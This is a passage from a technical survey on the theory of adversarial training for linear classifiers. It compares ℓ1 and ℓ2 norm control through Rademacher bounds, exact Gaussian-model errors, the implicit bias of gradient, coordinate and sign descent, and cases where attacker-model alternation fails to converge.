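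$$\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F})\;\le\;\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt m}\,\max\big(d^{\,1/p^*-1/r},\,1\big).$$

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved a bound of this form for ℓ∞ attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended it to every ℓp attack. Both teams also proved lower bounds. Awasthi and colleagues showed that the complexity under attack is at least the ordinary complexity and at least the attack term divided by $\sqrt2$, so the formula estimates the complexity to within a small constant factor.

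The dimension $d$ matters because the learner limits $\|w\|_r$, while the damage depends on $\|w\|_{p^*}$. The factor $\max(d^{1/p^*-1/r},1)$ is the largest $\|w\|_{p^*}$ that a vector with $\|w\|_r=1$ can have. For example, take $d=512$ and $\|w\|_2=1$. If only one weight is nonzero, the ℓ1 norm is 1. If all 512 weights have the same size, each has magnitude $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.044$, and the ℓ1 norm is $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore do about 22.6 times as much damage to the second classifier as to the first, but limiting only the ℓ2 norm doesn't favour either one.

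The factor for other pairs of norms, again with 512 inputs, is as follows.

| Norm kept small | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 22.6 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 512 | 22.6 | 1 |

Awasthi and colleagues advised limiting a norm whose exponent $r$ is no larger than $p^*$, the exponent of the attack's dual norm, because the dependence on dimension then disappears. For ℓ∞ attacks, $p^*=1$, so ℓ1 is the only such norm. Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random samples of 1,000 MNIST digits and found that adding an ℓ1 penalty to the adversarial loss reduced the robust generalisation gap. They also found that the gap grew with the number of input dimensions.

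### Sparse and dense data

The ℓ1 norm looks like a safe choice against every attack in the table because the table compares the norms at the same limit $W$. A limit of 1 on the ℓ1 norm is far stricter than a limit of 1 on the ℓ2 norm, and it may exclude every classifier that fits the data. Tsilivis and colleagues pointed out that the limit has to be large enough to include a good classifier, and that how large depends on the norm.

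They assumed that some weight vector $w^*$ classifies every possible input correctly under attack. Scale it so that its attacked scores are all at least 1. A learner who looks for the smallest weights with this property on the training set will then find weights no larger than $w^*$, with a training loss $\hat L$ of zero. The bounds above give an error under attack of at most $2C/\sqrt m$ plus the term in $\delta$, where $C$ is

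$$C_1=\|w^*\|_1\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\log(2d)}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)\quad\text{or}\quad C_2=\|w^*\|_2\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{2}\Big)$$

for an ℓ∞ attack, depending on whether the learner keeps the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm small.

Which one is smaller depends on how many entries of $w^*$ and of the inputs are nonzero. Tsilivis and colleagues called a vector dense if almost all its entries have a size of around 1, and $k$-sparse if only $k$ of them do and the rest are zero. This gives four cases. For $d=512$, $k=4$ and nonzero entries of size exactly 1, the values of $C$ are:

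| True classifier | Inputs | $C_1$ (ℓ1 norm kept small) | $C_2$ (ℓ2 norm kept small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 1,906 + 256ε | 512 + 256ε |
| 4-sparse | Dense | 14.9 + 2ε | 45.3 + 22.6ε |
| Dense | 4-sparse | 1,906 + 256ε | 45.3 + 256ε |
| 4-sparse | 4-sparse | 14.9 + 2ε | 4 + 22.6ε |

A different scaling of $w^*$ would multiply both entries in a row by the same number, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

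When the true classifier is sparse, the attack term is 22.6ε under ℓ2 control and 2ε under ℓ1 control. Since the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, offsetting a term about 11 times as large takes about 128 times as many examples. In general, ℓ2 control needs $d/k$ times as many examples, a factor that grows with the number of irrelevant inputs. When the true classifier is dense, the two attack terms are equal because its weights are spread evenly, which makes its ℓ1 norm as large as its ℓ2 norm allows.

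The factor of 128 applies only if the attack term dominates, which it does not with 512 inputs. An attacker with a radius of 1 can erase any entry of size 1, so learning is possible only at smaller radii. With sparse inputs and a sparse classifier, $C_2$ is smaller than $C_1$ until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.53. Even at $\varepsilon=1$, $C_2$ is only 1.6 times as large as $C_1$, which corresponds to 2.5 times as many examples. The ordinary term in $C_1$ limits the benefit, because the learner must still find out which 4 of the 512 inputs matter. The advantage becomes large in higher dimensions. With a million inputs and $\varepsilon=0.5$, $C_2$ is 22 times as large as $C_1$, which corresponds to about 500 times as many examples.

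With dense inputs and a sparse classifier, most of the advantage of ℓ1 control is present even without an attack. The ratio of $C_2$ to $C_1$ is 3 at $\varepsilon=0$ and 4 at $\varepsilon=1$, which corresponds to 9 and 16 times as many examples for ℓ2 control as for ℓ1 control.

### Where ℓ1 control loses

If the inputs are sparse but the true classifier is dense, $C_1$ is about 42 times as large as $C_2$ without an attack. Text classification can fit this case, because a document contains few of the words in a dictionary, while almost any word may be weak evidence of its topic. Sparse inputs have a small ℓ2 norm, which keeps $C_2$ low. Keeping the classifier's ℓ1 norm small favours classifiers that rely on a few words, which cannot classify documents that contain none of them.

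The ℓ1 norm remains the worse choice here even under a stronger attack. An input with four entries of size 1 has a score of at most 4 under $w^*$, and the attack lowers the score by $512\varepsilon$. So $w^*$ can withstand the attack, as assumed, only if the radius $\varepsilon$ is at most $4/512\approx0.008$. Within that limit, the attack term is at most 2, and $C_1$ is still at least 40 times as large as $C_2$.

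These numbers probably exaggerate the disadvantage of ℓ1 control. The expression for $C_1$ uses only the largest entry of the inputs and ignores how rarely each entry is nonzero. Awasthi and colleagues proved a sharper bound on the ordinary complexity, which uses the size of each coordinate across the whole training set. If the nonzero entries are spread evenly over the coordinates, each one is nonzero in only 1 of 128 examples, and the ordinary term under ℓ1 control falls from 1,906 to about 168. The sharper bound still favours ℓ2 control, because the ordinary term is 3.7 times as large under ℓ1. Offsetting that difference would take about 14 times as many examples, compared with nearly 1,800 times as many under the cruder bound.

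Keeping the classifier's weights small in the dual norm of the attack is a reasonable default when only a few inputs matter. For a dense classifier, it does not improve these bounds and can be harmful.

### What upper bounds can prove about sample needs

An upper bound shows that a certain number of examples is enough, but not that fewer would fail, so a method with a larger bound may still do just as well in practice. Proving that ℓ2 control needs more examples than ℓ1 control would require a lower bound on the error of the classifier that ℓ2 control selects. The lower bounds of Yin and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues are instead on the complexity, which concerns the most misleading classifier in the whole set, and training may return a much better one. Yin and colleagues acknowledged this distinction, but argued that complexity also gives the right order of magnitude for the largest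 gap between training and test loss within a set, and can therefore be a tight guide to generalisation in many settings.

The bounds can also be very loose. With dense inputs and a dense classifier whose smallest attacked score is 1, $2C_2/\sqrt m$ falls below 1 only after about a million examples, even for tiny radii. Until then the bound guarantees nothing, because no error rate exceeds 1. A linear classifier with 512 weights needs far fewer examples than that. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Cullina and colleagues that attacks do not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, a measure of flexibility that essentially counts their weights, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough with or without an attacker. Norm-based bounds are useful when they guarantee success with fewer examples, and an unsuitable norm can remove this advantage.

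For deep networks, the bounds give less guidance on the choice of norm. Yin and colleagues showed that the complexity under ℓ∞ attacks grows at least like $\sqrt d$ for ReLU networks when only the product of the layers' spectral norms is limited. Limiting the ℓ1 norm of the first layer removed this dependence in a bound for networks with one hidden layer, but only for a substitute loss that is easier to compute than the attacked one. Awasthi and colleagues bounded the complexity under the true attacked loss for networks with one hidden layer. Their bound again contains the factor $\max(d^{1/p^*-1/r},1)$, but it also has a factor that grows with the square root of both the dimension and the number of neurons, which no choice of norm removes.

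*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) closed much of this distance. Its bound for deep networks under the true attacked loss matches the best bound of the same type for ordinary training, except that it contains the length of the attacked inputs instead of the clean ones. An ℓ∞ attack increases that length by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at the usual radius of 8/255 the attack adds at most 1.7 to a typical length of about 28, or 6%. This increase is too small to explain a 50-point gap between training and test accuracy under attack. The other quantities in the bound are the norms of the weights and the margin, so if the theory can explain the gap, the explanation must lie in the solutions that training finds.

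### Exact errors for Gaussian data

Comparing actual errors instead of bounds requires a specific model of the data. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) uses one in which the error can be calculated exactly. Each input has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and a true weight vector $w^*$ with independent random entries determines the label, with or without noise. The learner minimises the attacked logistic loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_r^r$. The number of examples $m$ and the dimension $d$ go to infinity while their ratio $\alpha=m/d$ stays fixed.

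In this limit the randomness of the training set averages out, and the error depends on the learned weights' overlap with the true weights, their ℓ2 norm, and their norm dual to the attack. A theorem about Gaussian matrices reduces the original minimisation in $d$ unknowns to eight equations in eight unknowns, which a computer can solve. Vilucchio and colleagues also compared the resulting curves with simulations in 1,000 coordinates.

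Much as Zhai and colleagues did, they split the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that the attacker can push across the decision boundary. Without label noise, both have simple formulas. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the learned weights $w$ and the true weights $w^*$. Then

$$E_{\text{ord}}=\frac{\theta}{\pi},\qquad E_{\text{bnd}}=2\int_0^{t}\Phi(z\cot\theta)\,\varphi(z)\,dz,\qquad t=\varepsilon\,\frac{\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_2},$$

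where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the distribution function of a standard normal variable. The ordinary error depends only on the direction of the weights. The boundary error also depends on the ratio of the dual norm to the ℓ2 norm, since the score divided by $\|w\|_2$ is a standard normal variable and the attack shifts it by up to $t$.

For an ℓ∞ attack this ratio is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, which is 1 if a single weight is nonzero and about $0.8\sqrt d$ if the weights are normally distributed. Vilucchio and colleagues shrink the radius $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ so that the attack doesn't become overwhelming as $d$ grows, and the radii they give are the rescaled $\varepsilon_0=\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With 1,000 coordinates, $\varepsilon_0=0.2$ allows each coordinate to change by at most about 0.006.

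An ℓ1 penalty can lower the boundary error by making the weights sparse, but it may also turn them away from the true direction and raise the ordinary error. Which effect is larger depends on the attack radius $\varepsilon_0$ and the amount of data $\alpha$. Vilucchio and colleagues drew a phase diagram over these two quantities, tuning the strength $\lambda$ separately for each penalty. The ℓ1 penalty beat the ℓ2 penalty where the attack was strong and data were scarce.

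The best exponent $r$ can take values other than 1 and 2. At one sample per dimension, it moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the ℓ∞ attack grew stronger, so an intermediate penalty gave the lowest error for some radii. The same pattern held for other attacks with a tenth of a sample per dimension. Under ℓ3/2 attacks, for example, the best exponent approached 3, the exponent of the dual norm. This makes it unlikely that ℓ1 penalties give lower error merely because sparse classifiers perform well in general. Fixing $\lambda$ instead of tuning it did not change the pattern.

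They also tested the idea on an attack outside the ℓp family, in which half of the coordinates were harder for the attacker to change than the other half. Of the three penalties they compared, the one based on the dual norm performed best, and its lead grew with the attack radius. This penalty penalises weights more heavily on the coordinates that are easier to change.

If the true weights are normally distributed, both the inputs and the true classifier in this model are dense. For that case, the upper bounds had equal attack terms for the two norms and a smaller ordinary term for ℓ2, so they gave no reason to prefer ℓ1 at any radius. The exact calculation shows that ℓ1 can still be the better choice. A likely reason is that the bounds allow the learned weights to be as large as the true ones. With few examples, a learner can fit the training set with far fewer nonzero weights than the true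 classifier has, and such weights are less vulnerable to the attack.

### How high is the error where ℓ1 wins?

The ℓ1 penalty has its clearest advantage when there is very little data, but the classifier has then learned almost nothing. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the learned weights become nearly perpendicular to the true ones, and the ordinary error approaches 50% under every penalty. Using power laws fitted to numerical solutions, not a proof, Vilucchio and colleagues found that the boundary error under ℓ∞ attacks vanishes in this limit only for $r=1$. The total error therefore approaches 50% with the ℓ1 penalty and a higher value with the others. A classifier that gives every input the same answer also has an error of 50%, with or without an attack.

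A simple learner that averages its examples, as in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, gives a rough idea of the error at other amounts of data. For this learner, the present model gives $\tan\theta=\sqrt{\pi/(2\alpha)}$. With normally distributed true weights and $\varepsilon_0=0.2$, the formulas above give these errors.

| Samples per dimension | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
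| 0.01 | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 48.6% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 19.4% |

The boundary error is only 6 to 7 percentage points throughout, which is the most that sparser weights could remove without also improving their direction. At one sample per dimension, removing all of it without lowering ordinary accuracy would help as much as having 2.4 times as many examples. A real penalty would achieve less, because making the weights sparse usually changes their direction too.

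Stronger attacks leave more room for improvement, but they also make the task harder. At $\varepsilon_0=1$ and one sample per dimension, the averaging classifier is wrong on 64% of attacked inputs, which is worse than always predicting the same class. Adversarial training with a well-tuned penalty should do better than averaging, but the formulas show why the largest differences between penalties tend to occur where the errors are high. The data probably need more structure than this model has, such as a true classifier that relies on few input coordinates, for the choice of norm to save many examples at a useful accuracy.

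The comparison also assumes a tuned $\lambda$ for each penalty. An optimiser that reaches small-norm solutions without a penalty corresponds to the limit $\lambda \to 0$, so its advantage could be larger or smaller than the phase diagram indicates.

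## Which solution does each optimiser reach when a linear model is trained adversarially?

According to theory, when a linear model is trained adversarially without a penalty in the loss, steepest descent in a norm moves towards the weights that are smallest in that norm among those that classify every training point correctly under attack. The solution therefore depends on the optimiser's norm and the attack. The choice of optimiser matters more at some attack radii than at others.

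Two training points, $x_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, both with label $+1$, are enough to show which solution each optimiser reaches under an ℓ∞ attack of radius $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier, a negative example $x$ is equivalent to a positive example $-x$, so using only positive examples loses no generality. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, used these points with $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$ to study how fast adversarial training converges. Varying $\varepsilon$ shows which solution it converges to.

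### The worst-case loss

The worst ℓp attack lowers every score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. With the exponential loss, the loss over the whole training set is therefore

$$\tilde L(w)=\sum_i e^{-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}} = e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}\,L(w),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss. The attack multiplies $L$ by a common factor because it costs every example the same amount. In logarithms,

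$$\log\tilde L(w)=\log L(w)+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}.$$

If a classifier is right on every training point, scaling up its weights lowers $\log L$ roughly in proportion to their size and raises the attack term in proportion too. Neither term becomes negligible, so the attack keeps influencing the direction of the weights however long training runs.

In a linear model, the gradient of the loss at the attacked points, with those points held fixed, equals the gradient of $\tilde L$. Under an ℓ∞ attack, each example contributes $y_ix_i-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, times its loss, to the negative gradient. Adversarial training with a given optimiser is therefore the same as running that optimiser on $\tilde L$. Where $\tilde L$ has a kink, for example where a weight is zero under an ℓ∞ attack, the optimiser uses a subgradient. This is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function at that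 point and never rises above it.

Suppose both weights in the example are positive. Then $x_1$ pushes the second weight up with strength $\tfrac14-\varepsilon$ and $x_2$ with strength $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, each multiplied by the loss on that point. Both push upwards if $\varepsilon$ is less than $\tfrac14$, but above $\tfrac14$, $x_1$ pushes downwards. Since $x_1$ also has the lower score and hence the larger loss, it eventually stops the second weight from growing while the first continues to grow.

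### From gradient descent to any norm

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Rajput and colleagues, 2019) studies logistic regression under ℓ2 attacks of radius $\varepsilon$ smaller than the data's ℓ2-margin $\gamma$. It proves that gradient descent drives the worst-case loss to zero, and that after a number of steps polynomial in $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$, every training point is at least $\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary. This is the goal of adversarial training, but many classifiers meet it, and the result does not determine which one training approaches.

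Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, found the limit. With the exponential loss, zero starting weights and small constant steps, the direction of the weights converges to the solution of

$$\min_w\|w\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\ge1\ \text{ for all } i .$$

This is the support vector machine with attacked scores instead of ordinary ones. The proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially as the dimension grows. For ℓ∞ attacks and the logistic loss, Feng and Paudice later proved the same limit for gradient descent with any constant step size.

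Tsilivis and colleagues extended the result from gradient descent to steepest descent in any ℓr norm. Write

$$\rho_r(\varepsilon)=\max_{w\ne0}\ \min_i\ \frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_r}$$

for the largest robust margin that any classifier achieves on the training set when the ℓr norm measures its weights. Their theorem assumes robustly separable data, the exponential loss, an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation, and an optimiser that uses the whole training set and takes infinitely small steps. From any starting point, the robust margin of the weights then converges to $\rho_r(\varepsilon)$. Equivalently, the optimiser approaches the solution of the problem above with $\|w\|_r$ in place of $\|w\|_2$.

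The proof follows the one for ordinary training, with one new step. Let $u$ be a direction that achieves $\rho_r(\varepsilon)$, scaled so that $\|u\|_r=1$, and let $\ell_i$ be the attacked loss on example $i$. The negative gradient is

$$-\nabla\tilde L(w)=\sum_i\ell_i\,(y_ix_i-\varepsilon s),$$

where $s$ is a subgradient of $\|w\|_{p^*}$. The term $\varepsilon s$ comes from the attack that is worst for the current weights $w$. This attack lowers the score of $u$ by $\varepsilon\langle u,s\rangle$, which is at most $\varepsilon\|u\|_{p^*}$, the damage from the attack that is worst for $u$. For example, if the current weights are $(1,-1)$, an ℓ∞ attacker lowers the first input and raises the second. This costs the classifier $(3,1)$ only $2\varepsilon$, while the attack that is worst for $(3,1)$ costs it $4\varepsilon$.

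So $u$ still scores at least $\rho_r(\varepsilon)$ on every attacked example, and it follows that

$$\|\nabla\tilde L(w)\|_{r^*}\ \ge\ \langle u,-\nabla\tilde L(w)\rangle\ \ge\ \rho_r(\varepsilon)\,\tilde L(w).$$

If $\rho_r(\varepsilon)$ is positive, the smallest attacked score per unit of norm again approaches its largest possible value, $\rho_r(\varepsilon)$.

The theorem doesn't cover small batches, momentum or an attacker who only approximates the worst perturbation. Tsilivis and colleagues chose infinitely small steps to avoid technical problems at the kinks. As in ordinary training, when several directions share the largest robust margin, the theorem doesn't determine which of them the weights approach.

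### The two points at different radii

For the two points and non-negative weights, the attacked score of $x_1$ is

$$\big(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\big)w_1+\big(\tfrac14-\varepsilon\big)w_2 ,$$

and the score of $x_2$ is never lower. Negative weights only make things worse, so each optimiser maximises this expression over weights of a fixed size in its own norm.

In the ℓ2 norm, the best direction is $(\tfrac12-\varepsilon,\tfrac14-\varepsilon)$ as long as both entries are positive. This gives $(2,1)$ at $\varepsilon=0$ and $(3,1)$ at $\varepsilon=\tfrac18$. From $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$ on, a positive second weight no longer raises the score, and the solution is $(1,0)$. In the ℓ1 norm, putting all the weight on the first input is best whatever the radius, so coordinate descent always tends to $(1,0)$. In the ℓ∞ norm, making the second weight as large as the first doesn't increase the norm, so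 sign descent tends to $(1,1)$ as long as a positive second weight raises the score, which holds for $\varepsilon<\tfrac14$.

The table shows each optimiser's limit and, after the colon, the largest ℓ∞ attack under which that classifier is still right on both points.

| ε in training | Gradient descent | Coordinate descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1): 0.417 | (1, 0): 0.5 | (1, 1): 0.375 |
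| 1/8 | (3, 1): 0.4375 | (1, 0): 0.5 | (1, 1): 0.375 |
| 1/4 | (1, 0): 0.5 | (1, 0): 0.5 | undetermined: 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 3/8 | (1, 0): 0.5 | (1, 0): 0.5 | (1, 0): 0.5 |

All these classifiers get both points right at the training radius and differ only in how much larger a perturbation they withstand. For gradient descent, increasing the training radius gradually compensates for the unsuitable norm. Sign descent doesn't improve until $\varepsilon$ reaches $\tfrac14$, where every direction between $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ has the same robust margin in sign descent's norm. Above $\tfrac14$, sign descent reaches the same solution as the others.

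The difference in margin between gradient descent and coordinate descent shrinks from 0.083 at $\varepsilon=0$ to 0.0625 at $\varepsilon=\tfrac18$. But the stronger attack also uses up more of each classifier's margin. The margin left beyond the training radius is 0.3125 for gradient descent and 0.375 for coordinate descent, so gradient descent has 83% as much as coordinate descent, the same ratio as at $\varepsilon=0$. A moderate attack can therefore leave the relative disadvantage of gradient descent unchanged.

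At exactly $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, gradient descent never sets the second weight to zero. The attack cancels the contribution of $x_1$ to that weight's gradient, but $x_2$ still increases the weight, by smaller amounts as the loss on $x_2$ shrinks. The second weight grows roughly like the logarithm of the first, so the weight direction still tends to $(1,0)$, though very slowly.

### The attack as a second norm

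The attack also has an effect like that of a second norm added to the optimiser's own. By the definition of $\rho=\rho_r(\varepsilon)$, every $w$ satisfies

$$\min_i y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\ \le\ \rho\,\|w\|_r .$$

If all the ordinary scores are at least 1, this becomes

$$\|w\|_r+\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho}\,\|w\|_{p^*}\ \ge\ \frac1\rho ,$$

with equality only for weights that have the largest robust margin and a smallest ordinary score of exactly 1. The optimiser therefore approaches the solution of

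$$\min_w\ \|w\|_r+\lambda\|w\|_{p^*}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho_r(\varepsilon)} .$$

The constraints no longer contain the attack. Li and colleagues first derived this form for gradient descent, and Tsilivis and colleagues stated it for other norms. A larger radius increases $\varepsilon$ and lowers $\rho$, which raises $\lambda$ and gives the attack's dual norm more weight.

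For gradient descent in the example, $\lambda$ rises from 0 at $\varepsilon=0$ to 0.32 at $\varepsilon=\tfrac18$, 1 at $\tfrac14$ and 3 at $\tfrac38$. The norms of the candidate solutions, each scaled so that its smallest ordinary score is 1, show the effect of this increase.

| Direction | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Sum at λ = 0.32 | Sum at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | **1.79** | 2.40 | 2.55 | 8.99 |
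| (3, 1) | 1.81 | 2.29 | **2.53** | 8.66 |
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | **2.00** | 2.63 | **8.00** |

Gradient descent under an ℓ∞ attack thus looks for a compromise between a small ℓ2 norm and a small ℓ1 norm. The optimality conditions show how the ℓ1 norm makes the weights sparse. Let $\bar z$ be a weighted average of the vectors $y_ix_i$ over the support vectors, the training points with the lowest attacked scores. The solution then satisfies

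$$w_j\ \propto\ \mathrm{sign}(\bar z_j)\,\max\big(|\bar z_j|-\varepsilon,\,0\big).$$

Adversarial training subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the average strength of each input and gives zero weight to inputs weaker than $\varepsilon$. In the example, this removes the second input once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\tfrac14$.

When there are many inputs, adversarial training with a small radius can make gradient descent much more robust. Feng and Paudice derived the solution for a single training example, where $\bar z$ is the example itself. If that example has 512 inputs, one of strength 1 and the other 511 of strength 0.044, coordinate descent uses only the strong input and withstands ℓ∞ attacks up to radius 1. Gradient descent without adversarial examples spreads its weights over all the inputs and withstands only 0.085. Adversarial training raises this to 0.115 at a training radius of 0.02 and to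 0.35 at 0.04. From a training radius of 0.044, less than a twentieth of what the best classifier can withstand, gradient descent matches coordinate descent and withstands attacks up to radius 1.

In real data, the average of an irrelevant input over the support vectors is unlikely to be exactly zero. If the input has random values and there are few support vectors, this average can easily exceed a small $\varepsilon$.

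### The largest separable radius

Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the data's ℓp-margin, the largest attack that a linear classifier can withstand on the training set. As $\varepsilon$ approaches $\varepsilon^*$, the robust margin $\rho_r(\varepsilon)$ falls to zero in every norm and $\lambda$ grows without bound. In this limit the optimiser's norm stops mattering, and every optimiser minimises the size of the weights in the attack's dual norm. Li and colleagues noted this for gradient descent, whose solution approaches the classifier with the largest ℓp-margin.

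One can also bound how much an unsuitable optimiser loses before that point. Let $w$ be the optimiser's solution and $v$ a classifier that withstands the full $\varepsilon^*$. The robust margin of $w$ in the optimiser's norm is at least that of $v$. If $\gamma_p(w)$ is the ℓp-margin of $w$ on the training set, this means

$$\big(\gamma_p(w)-\varepsilon\big)\frac{\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_r}\ \ge\ \big(\varepsilon^*-\varepsilon\big)\frac{\|v\|_{p^*}}{\|v\|_r}.$$

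For gradient descent and an ℓ∞ attack, both ratios of norms lie between 1 and $\sqrt d$, so

$$\gamma_\infty(w)\ \ge\ \varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon^*-\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}.$$

The guarantee is weak when there are many inputs and the training radius is small. In the example with 512 inputs and no attack during training, the guaranteed margin is only 0.044, and the actual margin of 0.085 is not much better. As $\varepsilon$ rises to $\varepsilon^*$, the guaranteed margin also rises to $\varepsilon^*$.

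Tsilivis and colleagues proved a corresponding statement for $\varepsilon=\varepsilon^*$, where the best possible robust margin is zero in every norm. Any classifier that still separates the attacked data achieves this margin, so it is a maximum-margin solution for every optimiser. They concluded that all optimisers produce the same solution at this radius, but the conclusion needs two qualifications. First, several classifiers may withstand $\varepsilon^*$. For a single point $(1,1)$, every direction with non-negative weights withstands ℓ∞ attacks up to radius 1. Second, the convergence proof requires a positive robust margin. At $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ in the two-point example, the worst-case loss cannot fall below 2, its value at zero weights, so an optimiser that starts from zero is already at a minimum. The agreement is therefore best understood as a limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches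 $\varepsilon^*$ from below.

Beyond $\varepsilon^*$, no linear classifier fits all the attacked examples. Li and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss then has a single finite minimiser, which ordinary training with a suitable explicit penalty on $\|w\|_{p^*}$ would also reach. Since $\tilde L$ is convex, any optimiser that minimises it ends at this point, so for linear models the optimiser's implicit bias matters only while the attacked training set remains separable. In the two-point example, the minimiser is $w=0$, which does not separate the classes.

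### When the optimiser matches the attack

If the optimiser's norm is the dual norm of the attack, so that $r=p^*$, the robust margin simplifies to

$$\frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_{p^*}}=\frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}{\|w\|_{p^*}}-\varepsilon .$$

The attack lowers every classifier's margin by the same $\varepsilon$, so their ranking doesn't change. The combined norm leads to the same conclusion, because it becomes $(1+\lambda)\|w\|_{p^*}$ and the factor $1+\lambda$ doesn't affect which weights have the smallest norm. A matched optimiser therefore has the same set of solutions with or without adversarial examples, at every radius below $\varepsilon^*$. If there is only one solution, the optimiser reaches the same direction either way.

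Coordinate descent is the optimiser matched to ℓ∞ attacks, which is why its column in the table never changes. On the same two points, gradient descent tends to $(2,1)$ for every ℓ2 attack of radius below 0.559, and sign descent tends to $(1,1)$ for every ℓ1 attack of radius below 0.75. Li and colleagues had proved the ℓ2 case. Their intuition was that ordinary gradient descent already finds the classifier most robust to ℓ2 attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues also cite Faghri and colleagues (2021), who identified conditions under which ordinary training produces maximally robust classifiers.

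Adversarial examples can greatly speed up a matched optimiser's convergence, but they do not change the solution it converges to. With an unmatched optimiser, adversarial training moves the solution towards the one that the matched optimiser would have found without adversarial examples. In this sense, a better-suited optimiser is a substitute for adversarial examples when the model is linear.

Coordinate descent is hard to use in practice. Tsilivis and colleagues found it difficult to run on the worst-case loss at large radii, even for linear models, and changing one weight at a time is too slow for large networks.

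Gradient descent can have the same preference for a small ℓ1 norm if the linear model is written differently. In a diagonal linear network, each weight is a difference of two squares, $w_j=a_j^2-b_j^2$, and gradient descent adjusts $a_j$ and $b_j$ instead of $w_j$. The model can still represent the same classifiers. But for a given $w_j$, the smallest value of $a_j^2+b_j^2$ is $|w_j|$, which occurs when $a_j$ or $b_j$ is zero. A small ℓ2 norm of the parameters thus means a small ℓ1 norm of the weights.

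Tsilivis and colleagues used this to show that, for diagonal networks, the ℓ2 problem in the parameters has the same optimal value as the ℓ1 problem in the weights, up to a constant factor. Their convergence result is weaker than the one for ordinary linear models. It assumes the loss goes to zero and guarantees only that the first-order optimality conditions hold in the limit. In the two-point example without an attack, the direction $(0,1)$ also satisfies these conditions, although it needs twice the ℓ1 norm that $(1,0)$ does. They expect that convergence to the true minimum can be proved.

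### When attacker and model take turns

All these results assume that the attacker responds to every small change in the weights. The attacker could instead fix the attacked points and respond only after the model has trained to convergence on them. At $\varepsilon=\tfrac18$, this makes no difference in the two-point example. Ordinary gradient descent gives $(2,1)$, the attacker lowers both inputs by $\tfrac18$, and retraining gives $(3,1)$. The signs of the weights have not changed, so the next attack is the same and the procedure has converged to the right solution.

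At $\varepsilon=\tfrac38$ it never converges:

| Current weights | Attacked points | Weights after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1/8, −1/8) and (1/8, 1/8) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1/8, 1/4) and (1/8, 1/2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 2) | (1/8, −1/8) and (1/8, 1/8) | (1, 0) |

When the second weight is zero, changing the second input has no effect, so the attacker does not perturb it. Training then gives the unperturbed input a large weight because it helps classification, and the attacker exploits that weight in the next round. The classifier $(1,2)$ withstands a radius of only 0.333, less than the $\tfrac38$ used in training, so it fails on $x_1$ in every second round.

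*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proved that the weights of a linear classifier can fail to converge under adversarial training. The classifier is trained with the hinge loss, which is zero once the score reaches 1, and a penalty on the ℓ2 norm. The inputs are independent of each other given the label $y$, and input $j$ has mean $y\mu_j$. An input is called non-robust if $|\mu_j|\le\varepsilon$, because an ℓ∞ attacker can then move its mean to zero or past it. If the model gives such an input a positive weight in one round, the weight becomes zero or negative in the next, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive. The weights never converge when there are enough non-robust inputs and the penalty is strong enough.

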